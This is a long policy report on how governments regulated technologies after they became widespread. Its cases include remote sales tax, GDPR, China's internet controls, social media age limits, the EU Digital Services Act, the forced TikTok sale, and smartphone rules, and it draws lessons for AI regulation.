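Forty-five American states have a general sales tax, which shops add to the price and pass on to the state. In *Quill v. North Dakota* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not make a mail-order company collect the tax unless the company had a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. Buyers still owed an equivalent tax, but hardly any paid it. When online shops appeared a few years later, the rule gave them a price advantage over ordinary shops, often of 5% or more.

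The exemption was an accident of timing, since the judges had been thinking about catalogues. The Court had also told Congress it could change the rule. The Senate passed a bill to do so in 2013, but the House never voted on it. By the time of *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), estimates of the states' total losses ranged from $8 billion to $33 billion a year. South Dakota, which has no income tax, estimated its own losses at $48 million to $58 million a year, or about $55 to $67 per resident.

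South Dakota passed a law in 2016 that covered any seller with more than $100,000 in sales or 200 transactions a year in the state. In a case about that law, the Supreme Court overturned its own physical-presence rule by five votes to four. The majority contrasted 1992, when fewer than 2% of Americans had internet access, with 2018, when about 89% did. By 2023 every state with a general sales tax had a similar law. The Government Accountability Office, a federal auditor, surveyed the states and found that they had collected more than $20 billion in tax on remote sales in 2021, though some of that reflected the growth of online shopping during the pandemic.

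Sellers had to deal with more than 10,000 taxing districts with different rates and exemptions. States made this easier by requiring marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay to collect tax for the businesses that sell through them. A few marketplaces thus became control points for a very large number of small sellers, which was possible only because so many people had started shopping online. South Dakota dropped its 200-transaction test in 2023, so businesses that made many sales of cheap items but had little revenue no longer had to collect the tax.

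Organised interests also helped this time. Chains with physical shops had lobbied for years to end the exemption, and by 2017 Amazon was already collecting sales tax in every state that had one, because it had built warehouses across the country. The states still lost a great deal of revenue to the delay, since South Dakota's law did not apply to past sales and other states generally followed it. But they regained the power to tax, at a cost they were very willing to bear, when adoption was close to complete.

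### Privacy in the European Union

The EU regulated privacy early, when only a few per cent of Europeans were online. Its 1995 data protection directive required companies to have a lawful reason for processing personal data and gave people a right to see what a company held about them. But it did not prevent the rise of an industry that tracked people across websites to sell advertising. Member states applied the directive differently, and the fines were usually too small to deter large companies.

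Its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. It kept most of the directive's principles but applied directly in every member state and allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

The economists Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found that a firm tracking visitors to travel websites could observe about 12.5% fewer people after the regulation. Those who remained were easier to follow over time, partly because the people who opted out had often been deleting their cookies, which made each of them look like several short-lived visitors. Samuel Goldberg, Garrett Johnson and Scott Shriver found that recorded page views and online sales fell by about 12% among EU users of more than a thousand websites. Part of that drop occurred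 because people who refused tracking disappeared from the data but continued to browse.

The costs were larger for small developers. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues estimated that the regulation drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. In the first weeks, websites shared data with about 15% fewer outside technology firms. Google lost less than its smaller rivals, so the market became more concentrated, although by the end of the year websites were using about as many of these firms as before. None of these studies puts a value on privacy, so they cannot show whether the regulation was worth its cost.

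The European Commission has since decided that parts of the regulation are too burdensome. In 2025 it proposed exempting more mid-sized firms from record-keeping, reducing cookie banners, narrowing what counts as personal data and making it easier to train AI on such data. The EU also adopted separate rules that year, which apply from 2027, to speed up cases involving several countries. The regulation changed companies' behaviour when about 85% of people were online, and did so on a larger scale than the early directive had. It reduced tracking but did not end it.

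### China's filters and licences

The Chinese government had much more ambitious aims, and it largely achieved them while the internet was spreading. In February 1996 it required all international traffic to pass through gateways run by approved state bodies. In late 1997 China still had only about 620,000 internet users, or one in every 2,000 people. In 2000 the government began requiring commercial websites to obtain licences, which officials could withdraw, and made companies responsible for banned material on their services.

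China tightened its internet controls as use grew. The government blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, when more than a fifth of the population was online. Later rules made people register for online services under their real names. The Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, when 54% of people were online, and Apple removed many VPN apps (tools for getting around the filters) from its Chinese store that summer. In 2021, when more than 70% of people were online, regulators limited children to three hours of online games in most weeks.

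This case partly supports early action, because the gateways were in place before almost anyone had a connection. The government did not have to predict social media in 1996 to benefit from them later. Collingridge recommended early choices that made later correction easier, and the gateways did so, though for censorship. They would have been of limited use without the licences and the power to punish companies, much of which came afterwards.

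China's internet filters can work without stopping everyone. In an experiment, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free tools for reaching blocked sites. About half never activated them, and free access alone had little effect on what the students read about politics. With encryption, by contrast, the US government needed to stop a small number of determined people and could not.

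China's internet controls have done severe harm. Police have jailed people for what they posted, and after deadly riots in 2009 the government cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months. In a 2015 survey by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, 86% of firms reported that blocked sites and tools had hurt them. A democracy could copy some of the methods, such as licensing companies, but independent courts and a free press would make the full system impossible to run.

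### Was early restraint right?

Many people credit the internet's success to governments that mostly left it alone. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that governments should treat AI the same way. He says people first marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws that stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. In his view, legislators cannot know how people will use the technology, and the companies best placed to advise them want rules that smaller competitors will struggle to meet. He would rather let judges extend old principles, such as negligence and defamation, one case at a time.

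Dickinson's main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers breaking into government and financial systems. In 1996 Congress extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. Some courts then read its ban on exceeding "authorized access" broadly enough to cover an employee who checked personal email at work in violation of company policy. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, by six votes to three. This history supports Dickinson's claim that bad wording is hard to remove, but much of the damage came from the 1996 amendment rather than the original law.

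Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call such laws "sticky" because firms build their businesses around them and then defend the laws. They point to proposed AI rules that apply above a fixed amount of computing power, which more and more models will exceed as computing gets cheaper. If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it, and sunrise clauses, which delay enforcement until the regulator has the staff and tests it needs.

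Encryption is good evidence for their side. The export rules rested on a poor guess about how software would spread, they weakened ordinary people's security, and remnants of them were still causing problems fifteen years after the government abandoned them. Britain's early and lasting rules on car registration are evidence against their side. But registration required little foresight about how cars would develop, and Dickinson's argument is much more convincing against detailed design rules.

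But declining to regulate also shapes what comes later. Section 230, often praised as an act of restraint, was an early law written for one technology. Dickinson accepts this and criticises the law for giving online companies a protection that offline ones lack. Judges had only just begun to work out who was responsible for users' posts when Congress overrode the Prodigy decision, and nobody can say what rules they would have developed if Congress had waited. Companies then spent thirty years building services that depend on the immunity, and anyone who wants to remove it now has to take those services into account.

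Doing nothing can have the same result. Congress never settled who pays when faulty software injures someone, and CSIS describes how user licences, private contracts and out-of-court settlements filled the gap. Software companies wrote most of those licences, and users had to accept them before running the program. Rules left to the courts can also be hard to change. Judges made the rule that exempted online sellers from collecting sales tax, and they took 26 years after *Quill* to undo it.

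Dickinson and Frazier reply that slow courts do less harm than hasty statutes, and that Congress can still pass narrow, temporary laws where a real gap appears. But temporary laws can also be hard to end. In 1998, when well under half of Americans were online, Congress barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access, to help the young industry grow. It kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016, when close to 90% of adults were online.

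## Social media: rules that came after saturation

Social media companies grew under the internet laws of the 1990s, including Section 230, and legislators added little to those laws during the companies' first dozen years. By the time legislators added more, adoption had nearly levelled off. The share of American adults using social media rose only seven percentage points between 2015 and 2021, to 72%, according to Pew Research Center.

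Pew's newer surveys ask about each platform separately. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) found that Instagram, TikTok, WhatsApp and Reddit were still growing. It also found that 84% of adults used YouTube, which is higher than Pew's last figure for social media as a whole, probably because many people watch videos there without thinking of it as social media.

| Year | US adults using social media | Main laws |
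|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5% | None |
| 2011 | 50% | None |
| 2015 | 65% | None |
| 2018 | 69% | Germany's Network Enforcement Act takes full effect |
| 2021 | 72% | None |
| 2022 to 2024 | 68% on Facebook alone (2023) | EU Digital Services Act (2022), British Online Safety Act (2023), US TikTok sale law and Australian minimum age (2024) |
| 2025 | 84% on YouTube, 71% on Facebook, 50% on Instagram | Australian age limit takes effect; first fine under the Digital Services Act |

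The 2025 figures are from Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025). Adoption curves differed somewhat in other countries, but social media was common in all of these places by the time their legislatures acted.

### Why governments waited

Some politicians tried to regulate early. In July 2006, when roughly one American adult in ten used social media, the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 to require schools and libraries that received federal internet subsidies to block social networking sites. The bill's supporters were worried about sexual predators. Librarians objected that it would cut off poorer children who had no internet at home. The Senate never voted on the bill.

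State attorneys general then pressed MySpace, the largest network at the time, to verify its users' ages. A task force they helped set up reported in January 2009 that children were more likely to be bullied by other children than approached by predatory adults, and that no available technology could verify ages reliably. Like dust from early cars, the harm that politicians noticed first was real but not the most common. The features that regulators now object to most, such as endless feeds ranked by an algorithm, were new or did not yet exist.

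Some existing laws already applied to social media. Since 2000, American websites have needed a parent's consent to collect personal data from children under 13, but only if the site is aimed at children or the company knows that a user is under 13. Most networks responded by asking users for a date of birth without checking it. The Federal Trade Commission could also punish companies that misled users. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises and accepted twenty years of outside audits. Even so, an app later collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

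Free speech was a further obstacle. In 2017 the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that kept convicted sex offenders off social media, because it blocked too much lawful speech. Many people also still thought social media was good for democracy, because they had watched protesters use it in the Arab uprisings of 2011. Russian interference in the 2016 election and the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 changed that view. The political will to regulate came from scandal, as it had for American car safety in 1966, long after most people had adopted the technology.

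### Australia's minimum age

In November 2024, Australia passed the first national law requiring social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The requirement took effect on 10 December 2025. Children and parents face no penalty, and parents cannot exempt their children. Platforms may not insist on government identity documents, so they also estimate age from selfies or account activity.

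eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report from Australia's online safety regulator, says that it focused on ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. They had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by March. Australia has about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so the first figure comes to nearly two accounts for each of them. Many belonged to the same child or were no longer in use.

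Surveys of families give a better idea of what changed. In eSafety's early 2026 survey of 898 parents, the share whose child had an account fell from 49.7% before the law to 31.3% after it. eSafety's larger study, which follows more than 4,000 children and families, found a smaller fall, from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March. Parents may not have known about every account. The share of children using the platforms, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The law allows children to watch YouTube without logging in.

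Children often did not need to evade age checks to keep their accounts. Among parents whose child still had an account, 66.8% said the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age. eSafety also found that some platforms encouraged users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age test, and that some let children repeat a test until they passed.

Independent studies found little change. One in the *British Medical Journal* followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 and found that more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms three months after the law took effect. Around 15 to 19% of adolescents used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% used someone else's, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 but rose among those over 16, whom the law did not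 cover. The law might therefore have prevented some growth in use among the younger group, though the sample was small.

A study published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in December 2026 surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 that July. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created one. The two groups total 162, so at least 26 teenagers had lost an account but still had another. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. Because the survey was small, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points on the 77% who still had an account.

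The age limit could work better over time as children who already had accounts turn 16, just as a standard for new cars works better as old cars are replaced. Everyone who was 8 or older when the limit began will have turned 16 by the end of 2033, and children who never had an account may find it easier to go without one than children who had to give one up. But this depends on platforms blocking new accounts, and eSafety found that many children could still open them.

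Enforcement has been slow. The regulator began investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on action against at least some of them by mid-2026. The maximum fine was A$49.5 million (about US$35 million), which Meta earns in roughly an hour and a half. In June the government introduced a bill to double it and to let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026) reported in October that the maximum had risen to A$109.2 million, but the Associated Press still gave the old figure in November.

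Also in October, the government said it would sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. The communications minister said the regulator was using her new powers to prepare the case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). Days later, Meta faced a separate class action over alleged harm to Australian children (de Guzman, 2026, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children*). Meta said the ban affected more than 1.5 million accounts in the first year (iTnews, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*).

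In November the High Court also heard constitutional challenges to the law. Reddit and a rights group, the Digital Freedom Project, argue that the age limit restricts political communication. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) quotes the mother of a teenager who had been a plaintiff. She was "fiercely afraid" of what social media could do to young people, but thought keeping them off it would leave them unprepared for its dangers.

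### The countries that followed

Other governments acted before these results were available. Brazil and Indonesia already have rules in force, and each of the other rows in the table below shows a step towards a law, with its date.

| Country | Age | Step and date |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 16 | In force since March 2026; younger users need an account linked to a parent's |
| Indonesia | 16 | Limits on high-risk platforms began in March 2026 |
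| Malaysia | 16 | Government announced a ban in November 2025 |
| Denmark | 15 | Parties agreed on a ban in November 2025; parents could allow use from 13 |
| France | 15 | National Assembly approved a bill in January 2026 |
| Britain | 16 | House of Lords voted for a ban in January 2026; government consultation opened in March |
| Spain | 16 | Prime minister announced a ban in February 2026 |
| Greece | 15 | Government announced in April 2026 that a ban would start in January 2027 |
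| Türkiye | 15 | Bill went to parliament in 2026 |
| Norway | 15 | Government consulted on a bill in 2025 |

Brazil's and Australia's rules apply at similar ages, but Brazil's lets children stay on the platforms under a parent's supervision, so they have less reason to lie about their age than children in Australia do.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union has concentrated on how platforms work. Its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms of every size, but the strictest duties fall on services used each month by at least 10% of the EU population, or about 45 million people (Peers, 2026). These services must assess and reduce the risks they create, submit to outside audits and give researchers access to data. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, which would be about $12 billion for Meta, based on its 2025 revenue of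 about $200 billion.

These duties begin only when a service has become very common. A legislature that believed control ended at the permeation stage would be unlikely to design a law this way. But the threshold also spares small companies and leaves the Commission only a few dozen services to supervise.

The European Commission's list of its actions up to 6 November 2026 shows three fines, only one of them against a social network. In December 2025, almost two years after opening the case, the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its paid blue checkmarks, keeping a poor public record of its adverts and obstructing researchers. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported that the Commission accepted X's plan for complying in July 2026. The other two fines, both in 2026, were larger and went to shopping sites, €200 million for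 Temu and €550 million for AliExpress.

The Commission opened its investigations of Meta in April and May 2024. Since October 2025 it has issued a series of preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram, to which Meta can reply before any final decision. In April 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta was failing to keep out children under 13, and called the company's own risk assessment "incomplete and arbitrary" (Sarah K, 2026, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate). In July it objected to features that encourage addictive use (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*). In December it added a finding on scam adverts, which had generated billions of views in the EU (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*,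 press release, 3 December 2026).

Meta settled one part of the case by making legally binding commitments to simplify the reporting of illegal content and give users more ways to challenge moderation decisions (Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026)). These commitments should help users, but they don't change the feed or the advertising business.

The Commission moved much faster against a new product. TikTok Lite, which launched in France and Spain in April 2024, rewarded people with points for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok suspended them itself two days later. By 5 August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. For TikTok's main app, the Commission took two years from opening its first case to reach even a preliminary finding on addictive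 design, in February 2026. It covers infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the recommendation system, which are most of what people open TikTok for.

This comparison is some of the best evidence in the report for acting early. Both cases involved the same company, law and regulator, but the rewards programme was weeks old, and hardly anyone had built a habit or a business around it. The regulator could act early on a new feature even though the platform itself had more than 100 million European users.

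The act has also strained relations with the United States. In December 2025 the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed it, from entering the country and accused him of pressing American platforms to censor speech.

### Forcing the sale of TikTok

The United States has no general law like the European one, but it did change the ownership of TikTok, one of its most popular apps. TikTok belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese company, and American officials feared that China's government could use the app to collect data or influence what people saw. President Trump first tried to ban it in August 2020, when it had about 100 million American users. Federal judges blocked his orders because the emergency powers he used did not cover personal communications and information.

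In April 2024, when TikTok had 170 million American users, President Biden signed an act of Congress that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell the app. If it didn't, app stores and hosting companies would face penalties of up to $5,000 for each user they helped to reach TikTok. The government could therefore enforce the law through Apple, Google and Oracle without punishing users. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

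TikTok was offline in the United States for about fourteen hours, then came back after President-elect Trump promised not to enforce the ban. He then postponed it repeatedly. The sale closed in January 2026, a year late. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15% of a new American company, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit. The new company licenses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm and retrains it on American data.

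The law succeeded where an earlier attempt, made when TikTok had far fewer users, had failed, because it had a sounder legal basis. The case also shows how an app's popularity can weaken a government's will to enforce a law, even one the courts have upheld. The law did less than many of its supporters wanted, since ByteDance still supplies the algorithm and kept businesses such as advertising and online shopping.

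India acted more drastically in June 2020, after a deadly border clash with China. It banned TikTok, which had about 200 million Indian users, and the ban has lasted. Many of those users kept watching short videos on Instagram and YouTube instead.

### Juries and the harm to minors

American parents, school districts and more than 40 states have sued social media companies over harm to children. To avoid Section 230, they mostly complain about the design of the services, such as autoplay and notifications, rather than about particular posts.

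The first big verdicts came in March 2026. A jury in New Mexico found that Meta had misled people about the safety of its services and ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties. A day later, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70%. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Meta and Google said they would appeal.

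Meta's share of the Los Angeles award was $4.2 million, which it earns in about eleven minutes. But thousands of similar claims are pending, and if 2,000 plaintiffs each won as much, Meta would owe $8.4 billion. Changing the product might then be cheaper. Higher courts could still prevent this, for example if the Supreme Court takes Meta's appeal and rules that Section 230 bars state suits over design.

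### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Even if a jury finds that a product harmed one person, a legislature setting an age limit needs to know whether social media harms teenagers in general, and researchers disagree about that. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in teenage depression in several countries after about 2012. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that the studies mostly show correlations, and that teenagers who are already unhappy may use social media more.

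The correlations between adolescents' technology use and their wellbeing are small. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) examined data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that this analysis combined social media with television and computers, and girls with boys. They put the correlation for girls and social media alone closer to 0.2, which would still explain only about 4% of the variation. However, the average effect can be small even if a few adolescents are severely harmed.

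Some studies provide better evidence about causes. Facebook reached American colleges one group at a time from 2004, and Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. In an experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020), adults who were paid to leave Facebook for four weeks felt better by a similar amount. Neither study involved children, and college Facebook in 2004 was very different from TikTok. In 2023 the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that research had not shown that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population.

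Weak compliance makes Australia's age limit much less useful as an experiment. Suppose losing an account improves a child's wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, as leaving Facebook did for adults. If only 10% of children lose their accounts, the average improves by 0.009 standard deviations, which a study of 4,000 children is far too small to detect. A finding of no benefit would then be almost no evidence about whether a well-enforced age limit helps.

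It is reasonable to believe that social media does a little harm on average and a lot to some children. Nearly every teenager uses it, so even a small average harm supports measures that inconvenience users only slightly, such as turning off autoplay by default for children. The case for keeping every child off the platforms is weaker, because some children, such as isolated or gay teenagers in small towns, find friends and help there.

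### What governments got back

Governments regained a good deal of power over who may use social media, who may own it and what the largest companies must disclose. They could do this after saturation because most use passed through about ten companies. But they could not always enforce their rules. One Australian law covered every large platform, yet most children who had accounts still had one three months later.

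The business model has barely changed. Platforms still earn most of their money from advertising, so a rule that reduces time spent on an app also reduces revenue, which gives companies a strong reason to fight it. Meta made commitments after the EU objected to how it handled complaints, but no regulator has yet secured a comparable change to Meta's main feeds.

Network effects make the problem harder. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for a month. The students wanted $59 on average if other students stayed, but would have paid $28 on average for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave together. A government might therefore help a teenager by removing all of their friends from a platform too, but Australia has so far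 been closer to removing a third of them, which mostly leaves that third out.

### Is social media a guide to AI?

Politicians who want to regulate AI soon often say that they waited too long with social media. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?*, from a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, calls the comparison a false equivalency. It says these politicians assume that early rules would have improved social media, though people still disagree about what counts as an improvement. Even on shared aims, such as protecting privacy, Congress has been unable to agree on how to achieve them. ITIF doubts that legislators could have done better twenty years ago, when they knew less, and warns that premature rules for AI could cost the economy a great deal.

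The early history of social media supports part of this. The bill the House passed in 2006 was a response to online predators and would have done nothing about recommendation algorithms. If the Senate had passed it too, schools would probably still be blocking sites under a definition written with MySpace in mind.

But ITIF also says that Congress should have passed a national privacy law years ago. This concedes that waiting had a downside, at least for a rule that didn't require forecasting how the technology would develop. Legislators could also have given researchers access to platforms' data in 2011 without predicting what they would find, and the argument about teenage mental health might then rest on better evidence than surveys. ITIF's objections do little to weaken Collingridge's advice to make mistakes easier to discover and correct.

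The comparison with AI has other limits. People stay on social media largely because their friends are there, which matters much less when choosing a chatbot. Social media's harms also built up over years and affected users most directly, while some of the harms feared from AI could be sudden and affect people who never used it. The late repair of social media's slow damage is weak evidence that such harms could also be repaired late.

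## Smartphones: chargers, app stores and school bans

Most teenagers reach social media on a smartphone, and smartphones had become almost universal well before any country set a minimum age for the apps. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) shows that smartphone ownership among American adults rose from 35% in 2011 to 77% in November 2016 and 85% in early 2021, and has stayed at 91% since 2024. Most of the remaining adults own a simpler mobile phone. Smartphone ownership is 97% among adults under 50 and 79% among those over 65, so the total may rise slightly as the population ages, but growth has more or less stopped.

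Ownership is also very high in western Europe. Since 2022, governments on both sides of the Atlantic have tried to change phones' charging ports, app stores, age checks on downloads and use in schools. Adoption was about equally high during each attempt, so it can't explain why some worked quickly and others are still in court.

### The charging port

In 2009, phones sold in the European Union used about 30 kinds of charger. The European Commission persuaded the main manufacturers, including Apple, to sign a voluntary agreement to adopt the micro-USB connector. But companies could comply by offering an adapter, so Apple kept its own port, and in 2012 introduced a new one, Lightning. The agreement lapsed in 2014. By 2018, half of the chargers sold with phones had micro-USB connectors, 29% had the newer USB-C and 21% had Lightning. The voluntary approach had removed most of the variety, but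 it had not got Apple, which had the strongest reason to be different, to give up its own connector.

The European Commission proposed a law requiring a common charging connector in 2021. Apple objected that a compulsory connector would hold back innovation, but the European Parliament approved the law by 602 votes to 13. According to the European Parliament's *Radio Equipment Directive*, a USB-C port became mandatory on a range of portable devices from 2024. The deadline for phones was 28 December 2024, about two years after the law passed, and laptops had until April 2026. Apple put USB-C on the iPhone in September 2023, ten months after the law passed and more than a year before the deadline.

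Two years was enough because a small number of companies design nearly all phones, and they release new models every year. USB-C parts were cheap and plentiful. Most Android phones already used them, as did Apple's laptops and many of its tablets, so Apple might eventually have switched the iPhone anyway. The law didn't apply to existing phones, so their owners didn't have to do anything. Someone who bought a new iPhone might need a new cable, but many people already had one.

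People also replace phones much faster than cars. If owners replace a quarter of all phones each year, the formula used earlier for car safety standards implies that 76% of phones will be built to the new standard after five years. At the 7% a year assumed for cars, the figure would be 30%.

The benefits were modest. The Commission expected consumers to save €250 million a year on chargers they didn't need, about 55 cents per EU resident. Still, the EU changed the design of one of the world's most profitable products when almost everyone already had one.

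Acting earlier might have produced a worse rule. If the EU had made micro-USB compulsory in 2009, it would have written a slower, more fragile connector into law five years before USB-C existed. The 2022 law lets the Commission update the standard as technology changes, but manufacturers have less reason to develop a better port if they can't sell it in Europe until regulators agree.

### Opening the app stores

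Until 2024, iPhone owners could ordinarily install apps only from Apple's App Store, and Apple took a commission of up to 30% on digital purchases. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which began to apply in May 2023, requires "gatekeepers" that run app stores to let people install rival stores and to let developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Gatekeepers are very large companies whose services connect businesses with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission named Apple and Alphabet, Google's parent company, as gatekeepers in September 2023 and gave them until March 2024 to comply.

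Apple then let European users install other app stores and choose a browser from a list. But it charged developers who accepted its new terms €0.50 for each yearly installation of an app after the first million. The developer of a free app with 5 million European users would have owed €2 million a year, even if the app earned nothing. Most developers stayed on the old terms. Google had less to change, since Android had long allowed other stores, but it restricted how developers could direct users to outside offers.

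In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for such restrictions. Apple loosened its rules on links two months later, but kept charging commission on many of the resulting sales, and appealed. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reports that €430 million of this was for the app store and the rest for favouring Google's own services in search results. The Commission gave Google 60 days to stop, after which it could face penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover. Alphabet's revenue was about $400 billion in 2025, so the maximum penalty would be about $55 million a day, and nine days of it would equal the app store fine.

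Google replied that the Commission's demands would create a loophole around its review of apps and expose users to more risk (Rao, 2026, *Google is facing a $1 billion fine*). That is a fair concern about links that lead people to install software nobody has checked, but a weaker argument against a link to a cheaper subscription on a developer's own website.

The companies have mostly lost in court, but the cases have taken years. Apple appealed in January 2024, according to Telecompaper's *EU court dismisses Apple appeals against 'gatekeeper' status*, arguing in part that its stores for different devices were separate services. The EU's General Court rejected that argument in July 2026 because all the stores connect developers with users (Xinhua, *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Apple could still appeal on points of law. The Commission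 fined Google €4.3 billion in 2018 for restrictions on makers of Android phones, but the EU's highest court did not settle that case until July 2026, when it upheld a slightly reduced fine.

A rough estimate shows why Apple fought harder over its App Store than over its charging port. Apple's finance chief said in early 2024 that the EU provided about 7% of App Store revenue. Outside estimates put the store's worldwide commissions at about $27 billion that year, which would make the EU's share close to $2 billion. Apple's €500 million fine was less than four months of those EU commissions. The Commission could have fined Apple up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or roughly $40 billion, but it had reasons to be cautious, including American threats to impose tariffs over European fines on technology companies.

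### Age checks on downloads

Several American states have used Apple and Google to control what children download. Utah passed the first law of this kind in March 2025, and Texas followed in May. The Texas law requires both companies to verify users' ages and to get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Allows Texas To Enforce Law Restricting App Downloads* (2026)).

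Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called the governor of Texas to argue against the bill. Meta supported similar laws because they would give Apple and Google a job that legislators elsewhere were giving to social networks. Meta was helping to pass a rule that spared it a worse one, as another industry had done with American seat belt laws in the 1980s.

A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, and compared it to making every bookshop check the age of every customer at the door. In May 2026 an appeals court paused that order and said Texas would probably win (Law360, *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*). A technology trade group asked the Supreme Court to block the law, calling it unconstitutional and too burdensome (Law360, *Tech Group Urges High Court To Block Texas App Store Law*). The court declined in July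 (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). Texas can therefore enforce the law while the case continues, but the justices have not ruled on whether it is constitutional.

One age check in the app store could replace separate checks by thousands of apps, and Apple and Google already know much about who owns each phone. But a child can still open many of the same services in a web browser, or use a phone registered to a parent. The law also makes adults prove their age, even to download a weather app. California passed a milder version in 2025, due to take effect in 2027. Whoever sets up the device enters the user's age, and no one has to show a document.

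### Phones in the classroom

American schools restricted phones long before most pupils had a smartphone. In federal surveys, the share of public schools that prohibited non-academic phone use fell from 91% in 2009–10 to 66% in 2015–16. New York City lifted its ban in 2015, partly because parents wanted to be able to reach their children. Restrictions have since returned, although an observer in 2016 could reasonably have concluded that the window for them had closed as smartphones spread. Barshay (2026), in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*, counts at least 40 states that have banned or restricted phones during the school day since 2023.

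Four recent studies have examined such rules, using quite different methods.

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodyear and colleagues | 1,227 pupils in 30 English schools | Schools with strict and permissive rules, at one time | No difference in wellbeing |
| Figlio and Özek | One large Florida district | Schools with heavy and light phone use, before and after a ban | Test scores up 0.6 percentile points |
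| Allcott and colleagues | 4,607 American schools that bought locking pouches | Similar schools without pouches, over time | Test scores unchanged on average |
| Burland and colleagues | 3.3 million American pupils | Schools with and without pouches, over time | Slightly faster progress in maths and reading |

*School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 schools in England that prohibited recreational phone use with 10 that allowed it. On a wellbeing scale from 14 to 70, pupils in the stricter schools scored 0.48 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.05 lower to 1.06 higher. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of 3 points would matter, so the result is good evidence against a large effect in either direction. Pupils in the stricter schools used their phones about 40 minutes less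 during school but not clearly less over the whole day, perhaps because they caught up at home.

The study has two weaknesses. First, it compares schools at one point in time, so it would miss a benefit if schools with unhappier pupils were more likely to adopt strict rules. The researchers selected schools with similar characteristics to reduce this problem, but could not remove it. Second, 16 of the 20 strict schools let pupils keep phones in their bags, so the study mainly tested a rule that pupils could break without being seen.

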